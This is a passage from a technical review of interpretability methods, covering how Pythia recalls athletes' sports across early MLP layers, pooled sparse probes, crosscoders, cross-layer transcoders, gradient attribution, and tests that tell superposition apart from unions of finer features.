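*Fact Finding* is a detailed attempt to identify those earlier neurons in a real model. Nanda and colleagues gave Pythia 2.8B prompts like "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", preceded by one completed example about golf. They selected 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model put more than 50% probability on the right sport. This threshold was meant to limit lucky guesses, though some may remain. Athletes suit the purpose because many people share a first name or a surname,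 so the model usually has to combine the two.

Attention in layers 0 and 1 first gathers the parts of the name at its last token. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then turn these into a representation from which a linear classifier can read the sport. Later attention heads, especially head 20 in layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

To establish this, the Google DeepMind team replaced or removed parts of the model and checked how many athletes it still classified correctly.

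| What remains of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| A linear classifier, built from the weights of head 20, replaces everything from layer 16 on | 98% |
| Also no text before the name and no attention from layer 2 on | up to 94% |
| The same, with the classifier applied after layer 6 | 85% |
| The same, without the MLP of layer 1 | 81% |

For two-token names, they simplified the first stage further, to a sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. The result, which they call the effective model, consists of that sum, five MLPs and a three-way classifier. It identifies the right sport for 86% of athletes in a filtered dataset, compared with a third by guessing. So attention plays almost no part in looking up the sport once the name is assembled, which narrows the search to about 50,000 neurons in five layers.

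The team set the boundary at layer 6 partly for convenience. Accuracy keeps improving as more layers are included, and they write that they could have stopped almost anywhere between layers 4 and 15. They chose layer 6 because gains diminish after about layer 5, and they believe the later MLPs mainly amplify the representation of a sport the model has already looked up.

The sport emerges gradually across the five layers. The Google DeepMind team trained a linear probe on the residual stream after each layer, using 80% of the names for training and the rest for testing. A probe scored about 50% on the summed name vectors alone, before any of the five MLPs. Some names are distinctive enough to identify the sport. Accuracy then rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger increase between layers 4 and 5.

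Accumulating evidence would produce a smooth rise, and a commenter on the first post suggested that the five MLPs do basically the same computation and together make the model confident. Nanda replied that the layers depend on one another too much for that. The team had tested this by ablating the path between each pair of MLPs. They replaced what the earlier MLP passes to the later one with its average, and left the earlier MLP's output to the rest of the model unchanged. If the MLPs worked in parallel, this would have no effect, but performance fell significantly, especially for paths starting at layer 2.

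The damage was clearer in the loss and in the KL divergence from the original predictions than in accuracy. This is expected when many components contribute to an answer, since weakening one of them rarely changes the top answer. The damage could also arise if the MLP of layer 2 makes some fixed change to every name, such as doubling the surname's vector, and later layers depend on that change. Removing it would then do harm even if layer 2 had computed nothing of interest.

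### Measuring where the AND happens

A more specific test asks which neurons combine the first name with the surname. If a neuron performs the AND for Michael Jordan, it should respond to the full name more strongly than its responses to the separate names would predict. The team's measure of this is the non-linear excess. With A for "the first name is Michael", B for "the surname is Jordan" and E for the average activation over matching names, it is

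excess = E(A and B) − E(not A, B) − E(A, not B) + E(not A, not B)

Suppose a neuron's input gains 2 from "Michael" and 3 from "Jordan", with a constant of −3. The inputs are 2 for Michael Jordan, 0 for Keith Jordan, −1 for Michael Smith and −3 for Keith Smith. The excess is 2 − 0 − (−1) + (−3) = 0, as it always is when the two names' contributions simply add. If the nonlinearity sets negative values to zero, the activations are 2, 0, 0 and 0, so the excess is 2 and this neuron has computed the AND itself.

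A later neuron that receives the first neuron's output would already have an input of 2, 0, 0 and 0. Its excess is 2 both before and after the nonlinearity, so it only relays an AND computed elsewhere. The change in excess across the nonlinearity therefore distinguishes neurons that compute the AND from neurons that relay it.

The team calculated this change for every neuron in layers 2 to 6, kept the positive changes, weighted each by the neuron's direct effect on head 20 and added them up. They then divided the total by the whole excess that reached the classifier through that head. If the neurons that write the sport also performed the ANDs, the ratio would be close to 100%. The median over athletes was about 23%, so much of the combining apparently happens in earlier neurons whose outputs pass through other neurons before reaching the head.

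Nanda and colleagues are wary of relying on this number. The measure is a difference of differences of differences, and they made many subjective choices in computing it, though they report that the result was robust to them. One choice was to treat a negative excess before the nonlinearity as zero, which could hide some ANDs, but their attempts to allow for this gave ratios far from 1. Together with the results from ablating paths, the measure is good evidence that intermediate features exist, but it doesn't identify them.

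There is also no fixed set of neurons for each athlete. The team took nine facts that the model knows about Michael Jordan, ablated every neuron in the five layers one at a time, and measured how much each ablation hurt the model's recall of each fact. Different facts mostly depended on different neurons. The effects were even moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, his draft year and the year he played in the Olympics, perhaps because both are years.

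### The baseball neuron

The team found a neuron that seems to be the kind a sparse probe is meant to find. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 (L5N6045) fires more on baseball players than on the other athletes. Its ROC AUC for detecting baseball players is 89.3%, meaning a randomly chosen baseball player activates it more than a randomly chosen other athlete 89.3% of the time. If its activations followed the normal curves of the five-layer example, this AUC would correspond to a δ of about 1.76 and an accuracy of 81% on balanced classes.

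The neuron also affects the output through head 20, raising the probability of "baseball" and lowering that of "football". Fixing the neuron's activation at its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and fixing it at zero raised the loss to 0.559.

The team didn't run a sparse probe, but a 1-sparse probe for "plays baseball", fitted to each layer, would probably select L5N6045, since it was the most notable single neuron they found. A researcher using that probe would then report layer 5 as the best layer and L5N6045 as the baseball neuron, and an ablation would seem to confirm this.

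Yet most of the mechanism lies outside this neuron. Holding it at its average raises the loss from 0.167 to 0.284, which lowers the typical probability on the right sport from about 85% to about 75%, so the model still usually identifies baseball players correctly. This isn't an exact measure of the neuron's share, because ablation can understate a neuron's role when others compensate for it. A probe for baseball also wouldn't be expected to select the neurons in layers 2 to 4 that combine names, because they needn't favour any one sport, and a best-layer score wouldn't show that these layers were involved.

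The neuron partly amplifies a baseball signal that earlier layers have already produced. Its input weights have a cosine similarity of 0.456 with its output weights, where unrelated directions would be near 0, so it responds to the same direction it writes. To test whether it does more than this, the team removed three directions from its input weights: its own output direction, the direction that promotes baseball through head 20, and the direction that promotes baseball over the other sports. Its AUC fell only from 88.7% to 83%, so it doesn't just amplify a baseball signal already in its final form. Earlier layers could still represent baseball in some other form.

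A second experiment failed to settle that. For each athlete, the team removed everything in the residual stream that the roughly 1,500 other athletes could account for, and applied the neuron to the remainder. Its AUC was still about 60%, where chance is 50%. The team concluded that this could mean either that the neuron used information peculiar to each athlete or that part of a shared baseball direction remained. If every baseball player's vector is the shared direction plus a lot of noise, removing the other athletes' noisy vectors may not remove all of that direction.

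L5N6045 probably isn't monosemantic either. In news text it fired in baseball contexts and sometimes in contexts about other sports, such as cricket. In Wikipedia text it also fired on "External" in the heading "External Links".

### What the team couldn't explain

Nanda and colleagues write that they "mostly failed" at the ambitious version of their goal, reverse-engineering the five MLPs. They ruled out the simplest account, in which individual neurons perform the ANDs and write the facts directly. Their best partial guess, which they call hash and lookup, is that early MLPs turn each full name into a representation nearly unrelated to those of similar names, and later MLPs look up the sport from it.

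Some evidence supports this hypothesis. A purely linear layer would preserve the relation between the four full names made from "Michael", "Tim", "Jordan" and "Duncan". The MLPs went 60–70% of the way to destroying it, compared with 20–40% for MLPs with randomly shuffled weights. But the pure form of the hypothesis predicts that the sport can't be read from the early layers at all, and the probe's steady improvement contradicts that. A mixed hypothesis, that early layers scramble the names and also look up some of the facts, fits the results but is very hard to disprove.

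The team suspects there may be little more to find. Knowing Tim Duncan's sport doesn't help anyone work out George Brett's, so a model has to memorise each case. A lookup table doesn't need tidy intermediate features, so training doesn't favour them. After six or seven months of full-time work, the team recommends treating the early MLPs as a black box and studying how later layers use the facts. They also admit that 1,500 facts are few compared with the 50,000 neurons they were trying to explain, which limits any stronger conclusion. In a later review, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and suggested other approaches, such as transcoders, which replace an MLP with a more interpretable substitute. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces the MLPs in an 18-layer model with a substitute that works across layers.

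### Later evidence from other models

*Fact Finding* covers one kind of fact in one model. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) examines a wider range of facts at a coarser level, looking for the layers that a model needs to apply to a name before it can answer. It uses 2,000 prompts for each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

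They first froze the name's representation after each layer to find the earliest point where the model still answered "German" without processing the name further. They then tried to skip layers before that point. The layers they kept processed Angela Merkel, while the skipped layers received activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the answer was still "German", the model could do without the skipped layers. They skipped as many layers as they could at each step.

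On average, the name was ready by about layer 5 in LLaMA and layer 8 in Qwen, and building it took roughly five layers in LLaMA and seven in Qwen. These counts agree well with the five MLPs in Pythia, given how different the methods are. The word "non-contiguous" in the title fits Qwen better than LLaMA. In Qwen, 78.6% of the paths skipped at least one layer, compared with only 33.1% in LLaMA, where most paths were unbroken runs of early layers.

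When Hochman and colleagues gave the later layers the correct final representation of the name but replaced all the earlier representations with those of the other person, LLaMA answered wrongly in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%. Other tokens evidently take information from the name while the model is still processing it. A probe on only the last of these layers would therefore miss part of what the model uses, even if it read that layer perfectly.

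When the search could use deeper layers, it found a different working path for about 80% of the facts in both models. These paths were longer and ended much later, around layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen. Their depth depended on the method. When the skipped layers received an earlier state of the same name instead of another person's activations, LLaMA's alternative paths ended near layer 18, but the length of its paths hardly changed.

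The greedy search can miss paths, so the models may have more alternatives than it found, but Hochman and colleagues don't know whether a model uses the deeper paths when nobody interferes with it. Their method also works on whole layers, including attention, and a layer can be necessary because it prepares the name for a later lookup or converts the result into a usable form. Knowing that five layers are needed narrows the search for the neurons that carry the feature, but it doesn't identify them or show whether a probe for the final label could find them.

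## Probing several layers together

The simplest way to look for a feature that a model builds over several layers is to train one sparse probe that can use neurons from any of those layers. Researchers can also train a dictionary of latents on several layers at once, or use gradients to trace the effects of individual neurons through the model.

### One probe over the neurons of every layer

In Pythia 6.9B, pooling the layers raises the number of candidate neurons from 16,384 to 524,288. Storage isn't much of an obstacle, since at two bytes per neuron per passage, 10,000 passages take up about 10 gigabytes, compared with a third of a gigabyte for one layer. The search is harder, because the pool contains about 33,000 times as many sets of three neurons as a single layer does. A researcher therefore depends even more on the filter that narrows the candidates.

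A bigger pool also contains more neurons that look good by luck. Suppose that none of p neurons carries any information about the label, and that the dataset has n examples, half of them positive. The largest separation δ that any of them shows by chance is roughly

δ ≈ (2/√n) × √(2 ln 2p)

With 2,000 examples, this is about 0.20 for one layer and 0.24 for the whole pool, so the risk grows slowly as layers are added. With only 200 examples, the figures are about 0.64 and 0.74, and a useless neuron could look like a weak but real one until the researcher tests it on held-out data.

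Neurons in different layers can also have very different scales. A filter based on raw mean differences favours layers with large activations. An L1 penalty does the same, because a neuron with large activations needs only a small weight. The usual remedy is to subtract each neuron's mean and divide by its standard deviation, using the training examples only. However, this gives rarely firing neurons extreme values. A neuron that fires on one example in 10,000 has a standardised activation of about 100 on that example, which can distort the whole fit, so it makes sense to drop such neurons first.

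In their work on hallucination, Gao and colleagues used a different scale, the size of a neuron's contribution relative to the output of its layer's MLP:

contribution of neuron j = ‖a_j o_j‖ / ‖Σ_i a_i o_i‖

Here a_j is the neuron's activation, o_j is its output weights, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. A neuron with a high activation but tiny output weights makes only a small contribution. The measure ignores the sign of the activation, which can be positive or negative in Llama-style MLPs. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of medical hallucinations, found that raw activations and these contributions gave AUCs within 0.003 of each other almost everywhere. But its main probe used one layer at a time, so differences in scale between layers couldn't affect it.

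### Why the pool fills with duplicates

Later neurons read from a residual stream that contains everything earlier neurons wrote, so many of them respond to information that earlier neurons already carry. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Lerner, Balcells and colleagues compared SAE latents in neighbouring layers and found that many were passed through from the layer before, while others were close to logical combinations of earlier ones. The study examined latents rather than neurons, but neurons read from the same stream.

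Duplicates affect which neurons a pooled probe selects. In the earlier example with five weak neurons in five layers, a layer-6 neuron that reads their sum is as accurate alone as the five are together. A sparse probe over the whole model would select that neuron and leave out the five that built the feature.

To find the builders, a researcher can enlarge the pool one layer at a time, first using layer 1, then layers 1 and 2, and so on. In the example, accuracy rises over the first five layers and then levels off, and the probe finds all five neurons before the layer-6 neuron enters the pool. Real layers won't separate this cleanly, but a neuron that enters late and replaces several earlier ones in the probe's selection is probably a reader. The probe will still miss intermediate neurons, such as one for a single athlete's name.

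### How much pooling gains

Gao and colleagues fitted their sparse probe to the neurons of all layers at once in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. It usually beat a probe on the same number of random neurons by around 10 percentage points or more, although in Llama-3.1-8B it did worse on questions about invented things (43.1% against 50.6%). They didn't report a comparison with the best single layer, so the results don't show whether combining layers was necessary.

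The replication by Cavus and colleagues shows that such a probe uses several layers. They selected neurons in Gemma 3 4B with trivia questions and in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the model, with biomedical questions. The three neurons selected in both models were in layers 16, 26 and 29 of 34. The replication also shows how much the selection depends on the set-up. Gao and colleagues' published percentage corresponds to about 35 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, while Cavus and colleagues selected nine for the same trivia dataset.

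Recent monitoring probes, which watch a model's activations for signs of trouble, do allow a comparison with single layers. The gains are mostly small:

- *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) averaged the predictions of probes on several layers and beat the best single layer in all nine conditions, but only by 0.0004 to 0.0086 in AUC.
- *PARALLAX* (2026) combined four layers of Llama-3.3-70B and gained 0.011 on one hallucination benchmark and 0.017 on another.
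- *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes on all layers performed about as well as those on one well-chosen layer. On two datasets, a small neural network used as the probe did worse with all layers than with one.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built probes at Anthropic to catch attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help. They found that probes on all layers worked better than probes on fewer layers.

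One reason for the small gains is that layers mostly contain the same information. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that, from three eighths of the way through three models, the AUC for a given concept varied by at most 0.04 between layers. Another reason is that choosing the best single layer by its test score inflates that layer's score. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured this inflation at 0.001 to 0.019 in accuracy, about the size of the reported gains from pooling. Where a comparison chooses the single layer this way, the real gain from pooling is a little larger than it appears.

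These results are weak evidence about pooling neurons, however, because monitoring probes usually read the residual stream or another dense summary of a layer. The residual stream at one layer already contains the sum of all earlier layers' outputs, while a layer's MLP neurons do not. To find out whether pooling helps for a particular feature, a researcher has to compare the pooled neuron probe with the best single-layer neuron probe at the same k.

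Another option, which takes less compute, is to fit one probe per layer and combine their scores. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) trains a second model to combine them. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests probes for sabotage and deception, takes a plain average over six layers and leaves out any layer whose probe had a training loss of 0.6 or more (guessing would give about 0.69). Averaging works well when each layer adds independent evidence, but it can't find a neuron that is useful only for correcting an error from a neuron in another layer, because each probe is fitted to its own layer alone.

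### Crosscoders

A pooled probe needs a label. A crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced at Anthropic, looks for features without one. It resembles an SAE, but each latent reads from several layers and helps to reconstruct all of them. If a_ℓ is the activation vector of layer ℓ, the latents f are

f = ReLU(Σ_ℓ E_ℓ a_ℓ + b)

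where ReLU sets negative values to zero and E_ℓ holds the reading weights for layer ℓ. The reconstruction of layer ℓ is

â_ℓ = D_ℓ f + c_ℓ

where D_ℓ holds the writing weights, and b and c_ℓ are constants. Training minimises

Σ_ℓ ‖a_ℓ − â_ℓ‖² + Σ_i f_i Σ_ℓ ‖D_ℓ,i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second keeps few latents active by penalising each latent i for its activation multiplied by the total length of its writing vectors D_ℓ,i. Lindsey and colleagues first normalise each layer's activations so that no layer dominates the error.

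The sum inside the ReLU makes this suitable for features built across layers. A latent can add up weak evidence from five layers before the ReLU determines whether it fires. A single latent can also represent a feature that persists through ten layers, instead of a separate latent for each layer.

The team trained crosscoders on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared them with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoders did substantially better on the combined loss, but at large compute budgets they needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss. For most latents, the writing vector was longest in one layer and gradually shorter in the layers on either side. This pattern could reflect a feature built across layers, but the team points out that a model could also produce the feature in one layer and amplify it in the next. They describe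 the work as preliminary.

Someone who uses a crosscoder to learn which neurons build a feature first has to find a latent that matches the feature's label, then trace that latent back to the neurons.

### Do crosscoder latents really use several layers?

Long writing vectors in many layers don't show that a latent depends on all of them. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tested this by setting the activations of one layer to zero at the crosscoder's input and measuring how much the latent changed. If S_ℓ is the average relative change when layer ℓ is missing, their measure is

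functional coherence = Σ_ℓ S_ℓ / max_ℓ S_ℓ

With eight layers, functional coherence ranges from 1, when the latent depends on only one layer, to 8, when it depends on all of them equally. If removing layer 3 changes a latent by 100% and removing any other layer changes it by 10%, the functional coherence is (1 + 7 × 0.1)/1 = 1.7. Norm coherence is the same ratio calculated from the lengths of the writing vectors.

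In a standard crosscoder trained on Pythia-410M, the typical latent wrote to nearly all eight layers (norm coherence averaged more than 7) but took its information from one or two (functional coherence averaged about 2).

Demou and colleagues trace this to two gaps in the method. A standard crosscoder learns separate weights for each layer, with nothing to connect them, and its loss doesn't penalise a latent for relying on a single layer. Their fmxcoder therefore builds the weights for all layers from a smaller set of shared components. It also hides each layer with 5% probability during training, while still requiring the crosscoder to reconstruct it. A latent that relies on one layer then fails whenever that layer is hidden. The two changes together roughly doubled functional coherence, but the shared components had no such effect without the masking.

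The researchers also measured how well latents predicted labels in six classification tasks, such as language and occupation. The table gives average F1 scores in percent.

| Model | SAEs on single layers | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder without masking | fmxcoder with 5% masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
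| Gemma2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Ordinary SAEs had higher F1 scores than a standard crosscoder in three of the four models. Both versions of the fmxcoder beat the SAEs in all four, but the version without masking did best, even though it was no better at spreading its dependence over layers. So the higher F1 scores don't come from reading more layers, and they aren't evidence that the latents represent features built across layers.

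High functional coherence doesn't prove that a model builds a feature across several layers. If all eight layers contain copies of a finished feature, masking encourages a latent to read several of them, since any one copy may be masked. The latent would then score highly even if the model had built the feature before the first of these layers. This could be true of Demou and colleagues' latents for US states and for negative words, which scored about 7. The experiments also covered only eight places in the middle of each model, with one training run per variant.

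### Cross-layer transcoders and their shortcuts

A cross-layer transcoder imitates the model's MLPs instead of compressing its activations. In *Circuit Tracing*, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, the latents there are

f_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

where JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The imitation of layer ℓ's MLP output y_ℓ adds up what the latents of this layer and all earlier ones write to it:

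ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{m≤ℓ} D_{m→ℓ} f_m

Training minimises Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² plus a sparsity penalty. When several MLPs strengthen the same feature, a single latent can represent all their contributions, which makes the description of the model much shorter.

But the account may be wrong. When the Anthropic team replaced all the MLPs of its 18-layer model with its largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts, which excluded easy cases where the model was more than 80% confident. For a given prompt, the team can add the remaining errors back so that the output matches exactly, but they note that this doesn't guarantee that the mechanism is the same.

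The training loss may also favour wrong mechanisms. The penalty on a latent depends on the length of all its writing vectors joined into one long vector. If one latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length √4 = 2, while four latents that each write such a vector to one layer have a total length of 4. The penalty also flattens out for large values, so the extra writing adds even less to it. The transcoder can therefore reduce the penalty by letting an early latent write directly to late layers, even if the real model reaches the same result through an intermediate step.

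Suppose a two-layer network outputs yes if exactly one of a and b is on and exactly one of c and d is on. Its first layer checks each pair, and its second layer combines the results. A transcoder can skip the second step by using first-layer latents that detect whole combinations of the four inputs and write the final answer directly to layer 2. Researchers trained a transcoder on such a network and got this solution, with perfect outputs and no active latents in layer 2. Anyone reading the transcoder would conclude that the model has no intermediate step, although removing the real layer-2 neuron destroys the answer.

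A lookup table for this network needs few latents because there are only 16 possible inputs, but a shortcut through a real model's computation may need far too many. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders trained to imitate one layer each showed no such imbalance. The imbalance is consistent with the cross-layer transcoder taking shortcuts but can't prove it, since nobody knows the true mechanism. The Anthropic team tests its explanations by changing latents' activations in the underlying model, and reports that the effects generally match the explanations, with some deviations.

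A possible fix is to measure the length of each writing vector separately and add the lengths, as Lindsey and colleagues did for crosscoders. The penalty for four layers would then be 4 either way. This removes the reduction in penalty but doesn't reward the transcoder for following the real steps, and in an informal trial on Qwen 3 models it made little difference to how active latents were spread over the layers. The transcoder may still leave out the intermediate steps, which is a serious risk for someone studying a feature built in steps.

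### Tracing effects through the neurons

Arora and colleagues avoid substitutes and work with the model's own neurons in all layers. They measure how much each neuron affects an output instead of how well it predicts a label. For subject–verb agreement, the output is the difference m between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms, such as "are" and "is" after "The parents". A neuron's attribution is

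attribution = (activation on "The parents" − activation on "The parent") × gradient of m

The gradient is the rate at which m changes with the neuron's activation. If the activation is 3 with the plural and 1 with the singular, and the gradient is 0.5, the method attributes (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1 point of the difference to the neuron.

Ordinary gradients are unreliable in a deep model because they describe only tiny changes. A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages them over steps between the two inputs. The team instead used RelP, which calculates gradients as if the model were linear around the input. It treats the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and part of each neuron's nonlinearity as constants. RelP needs one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients needed ten.

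To test a set of neurons C, they fixed every neuron outside it at its average and calculated

faithfulness = (m with only C active − m with no neurons active) / (m of the full model − m with no neurons active)

"Active" here means free to vary with the input, so a faithfulness of 1 means that C reproduces the full effect. They also fixed the neurons in C and left the others free. If C is complete, almost no effect should remain. For each of four tasks, they selected neurons in Llama 3.1 8B using 300 sentence pairs and tested them on 40 other pairs.

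With integrated gradients, neurons needed somewhat larger sets than SAE latents. RelP closed that gap and produced the set of about 200 neurons mentioned earlier, which did nearly perfectly on both tests. Neurons also avoid SAE reconstruction error, which is always present and has no interpretation. The comparison covers one narrow grammatical task and one family of SAEs, though the team reports supporting results for two Gemma 2 models.

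Their second case is closer to a feature built in steps. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The tracing returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups. The group for Texas had one neuron in layer 6 and one in layer 21, so no single-layer probe could have returned both. When they suppressed this group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing each of the six groups altered the model's top answer as expected, except for the group for the general idea of a state. These tests are somewhat easy to pass because the researchers chose the neurons by hand and chose how strongly to change each group.

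Attribution also credits intermediate neurons, which a probe for the final label would miss. If two neurons write the same information, attribution credits both, whereas a sparse probe tends to drop one. But attribution gives no credit to a neuron that only takes over when another fails. RelP also misses neurons that affect the output by changing attention patterns, because it treats those patterns as fixed.

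The method needs an output m to explain, but a feature such as "this text is French" doesn't correspond to one next word. A researcher could use the score of a probe on the residual stream as m. The attributions would then show which neurons in earlier layers raise that score, including those that act through other neurons. Arora and colleagues didn't test this use.

### Which method to use

If the goal is only to detect a feature, a probe on the residual stream of one good layer is usually enough, and averaging a few layers may help a little. Dictionaries and attribution aren't worth the effort for this purpose.

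A researcher trying to find which neurons carry the feature should start by comparing the pooled sparse probe with the best single-layer neuron probe at the same k and with a dense probe on the residual stream. If the pooled probe is no better than the single-layer one, there is no evidence that the final feature is spread over layers, although earlier layers may still have helped compute it. If the pooled probe is clearly better, adding layers to the pool one at a time helps to separate the neurons that build the feature from those that read it.

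If a probe on the residual stream scores well but the pooled probe scores poorly, the feature may depend on hundreds of neurons, on attention, or on intermediate features that don't resemble the label. Attribution is then the better next step, because it needs no training and identifies neurons that a researcher can test directly.

Cross-layer dictionaries are most useful when the intermediate features are unknown and unlabelled. They also require the most resources, and a latent that seems to span several layers needs checking on the original model. A researcher can do this by blocking an earlier layer's output from reaching a later one, as Nanda and colleagues did with the MLPs in Pythia. If that breaks the behaviour, the later layer depends on the earlier one's output, and a single latent for both may obscure a step in the computation.

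## Telling superposition from a union of finer features

A probe for "athlete" that scores poorly with one neuron and well with five could be reading a union of neurons for five sports. It could also be reading five polysemantic neurons that all fire on athletes and on many other things, which is how superposition would look to someone probing for this one feature. Gurnee and colleagues warn against taking such a curve as evidence of superposition. (Chris Olah of Anthropic discussed composition and superposition in a 2023 note.)

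### Three mechanisms behind one curve

Take a dataset of 1,000 names, 200 of which belong to athletes. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

In the union, each of five neurons fires on a different fifth of the athletes, or 40 names, and on nothing else. A probe with k of these neurons does best by flagging a name when any of them fires. It finds 40k athletes, misses 200 − 40k and raises no false alarms, so

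F1 = 80k / (80k + 200 − 40k) = 2k / (k + 5)

In superposition, each of five neurons fires on all 200 athletes and on half of the 800 other names, independently of the other neurons. The best probe flags a name only when all k neurons fire. It never misses an athlete, and each added neuron halves the false alarms, which number 800/2^k:

F1 = 400 / (400 + 800/2^k) = 2^k / (2^k + 2)

In an example of an intersection, the label is "living female footballer" and there is one neuron for each condition. Again 20% of the names are positive, and the rest are split evenly among the seven other combinations of living or dead, female or male, and footballer or not. Each neuron fires on all the positives and on three of the seven other groups. Any two neurons fire together on only one of those groups, and all three fire together on none.

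| Neurons in the probe (k) | Union | Superposition | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.89 | |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.94 | |

All three curves start low and end high, and at k = 4 the union and superposition have the same F1. The small differences in shape don't help to tell the cases apart in practice, because they depend on details the researcher doesn't know. For instance, if 60% of the athletes were footballers, the union's curve would start at 0.75 instead of 0.33.

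F1 also doesn't show how much information a single neuron carries. A probe would match the union neuron's 0.33 by flagging every name in the dataset, yet the neuron activates on 40 names, all of them athletes. The superposition neuron's 0.50 depends on how the researcher trains the probe. Only a third of the names that activate it are athletes, so an ordinary logistic regression would flag no names and have an F1 of zero. The F1 rises to 0.50 if the researcher gives the rarer class extra weight, as Gurnee and colleagues did.

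### Precision and recall of each neuron

The easiest test uses numbers the researcher already has. In the example, each union neuron has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, while each superposition neuron has a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 1. The researcher should fit a separate 1-sparse probe to each neuron the first probe selected, then calculate the precision and recall for each.

Gurnee and colleagues report that all their neurons for compound words, such as "social security", had higher recall than precision, which they note is consistent with superposition. But this is weak evidence, because the class weights favor recall over precision for almost any neuron. Suppose a neuron correctly classifies 90% of the positives and 90% of the negatives. With 200 positives and 800 negatives, its recall is 0.90, but its precision is only 180/260, or 0.69. Varying the threshold is more informative.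 As the threshold rises, a union neuron stays precise and its recall stays low, whereas a superposition neuron becomes precise only if its strongest activations happen to be on positive examples.

The neuron may also represent a broader feature than the label describes. The team probed Pythia 6.9B for passive verbs and found a neuron in layer 8 that fired on all of them. It also fired on neighbouring prepositions and similar words, and on past participles in clauses that modify a noun. These are all grammatically close to the passive, so superposition isn't needed to explain the extra activations. Precision and recall can't distinguish this neuron from one whose other activations have nothing to do with grammar.

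### Co-activation on the positives

The next test is to count how often two of the selected neurons fire on the same positive example. In the athlete example, the two neurons in a pair never fire together in the union, but they fire together on every athlete in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues propose this test for athletes, where a union means that only one sport's neuron fires for each person, but they don't report co-activation rates.

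The researcher should count only positives, because across the whole dataset the correlation between two neurons is −0.04 in the union and 0.17 in superposition, and a little noise could hide that difference. The researcher also has to decide what counts as firing, since real neurons' activations are rarely exactly zero. The threshold from each neuron's own 1-sparse probe is a reasonable choice.

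A low rate of overlap is evidence of a union only if it is lower than expected by chance. If two unrelated neurons each fire on a fifth of the 200 athletes, both will fire on about 4% of them, or 8 athletes, so finding no overlap would be good evidence of a union. But if each neuron fires on only four athletes, we would expect almost no overlap by chance either, so the test can't detect a union of many small kinds without a much larger dataset. Some overlap doesn't disprove a union, since a few athletes play two sports.

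Even a clear result shows only how the neurons divide up the athletes. A baseball neuron and a basketball neuron might never fire on the same person, yet each might fire on dozens of unrelated phrases, in which case "athlete" would be a union of polysemantic neurons.

### Why an intersection passes as superposition

Co-activation can't distinguish superposition from an intersection of broader features. If a model has separate neurons for living people, women and footballers, all three fire on every living female footballer, so the co-activation rate is 1. Each neuron also has perfect recall and low precision, just as in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't work for this kind of feature. They found neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive, so the example is plausible.

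One way to tell superposition from a union of finer features is to test inputs that fail one condition at a time. If each neuron detects a separate feature, replacing a living female footballer with a dead one should switch off only the "living" neuron. If "living female footballer" were a single feature in superposition, all three neurons would probably respond less. The test requires the researcher to guess the conditions correctly, because someone who didn't suspect that "living" was one of them would have no reason to include dead footballers.

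Otherwise, the researcher has to look at what else each neuron responds to. The "living" neuron also fires on living male politicians and living female chemists, who have an obvious property in common, whereas a neuron in superposition fires on unrelated things. The diagnosis therefore depends on the researcher's judgement of whether a neuron's other activations share a meaning.

### Separate probes for each kind

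A researcher who suspects a union and can label the finer features can probe for each one. In the union example, a 1-sparse probe for "baseball player" has an F1 of 1. In the superposition example, the same neurons fire on baseball players and every other athlete, so the best single neuron has an F1 of 0.125, and a probe on all five reaches about 0.30.

She also needs to check that these are the neurons the "athlete" probe selected. A model could represent "athlete" in superposition and also have dedicated neurons for baseball and basketball elsewhere in the layer. Good scores for the separate sports would then be accurate but irrelevant to the "athlete" probe.

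A failure is less informative than a success, because the model may divide athletes by country, league or era instead of by sport. Starting from the neurons partly avoids this problem. The researcher lists the athletes that activate each neuron, looks for what they have in common, and tests her guess on new names.

### Activations on ordinary text

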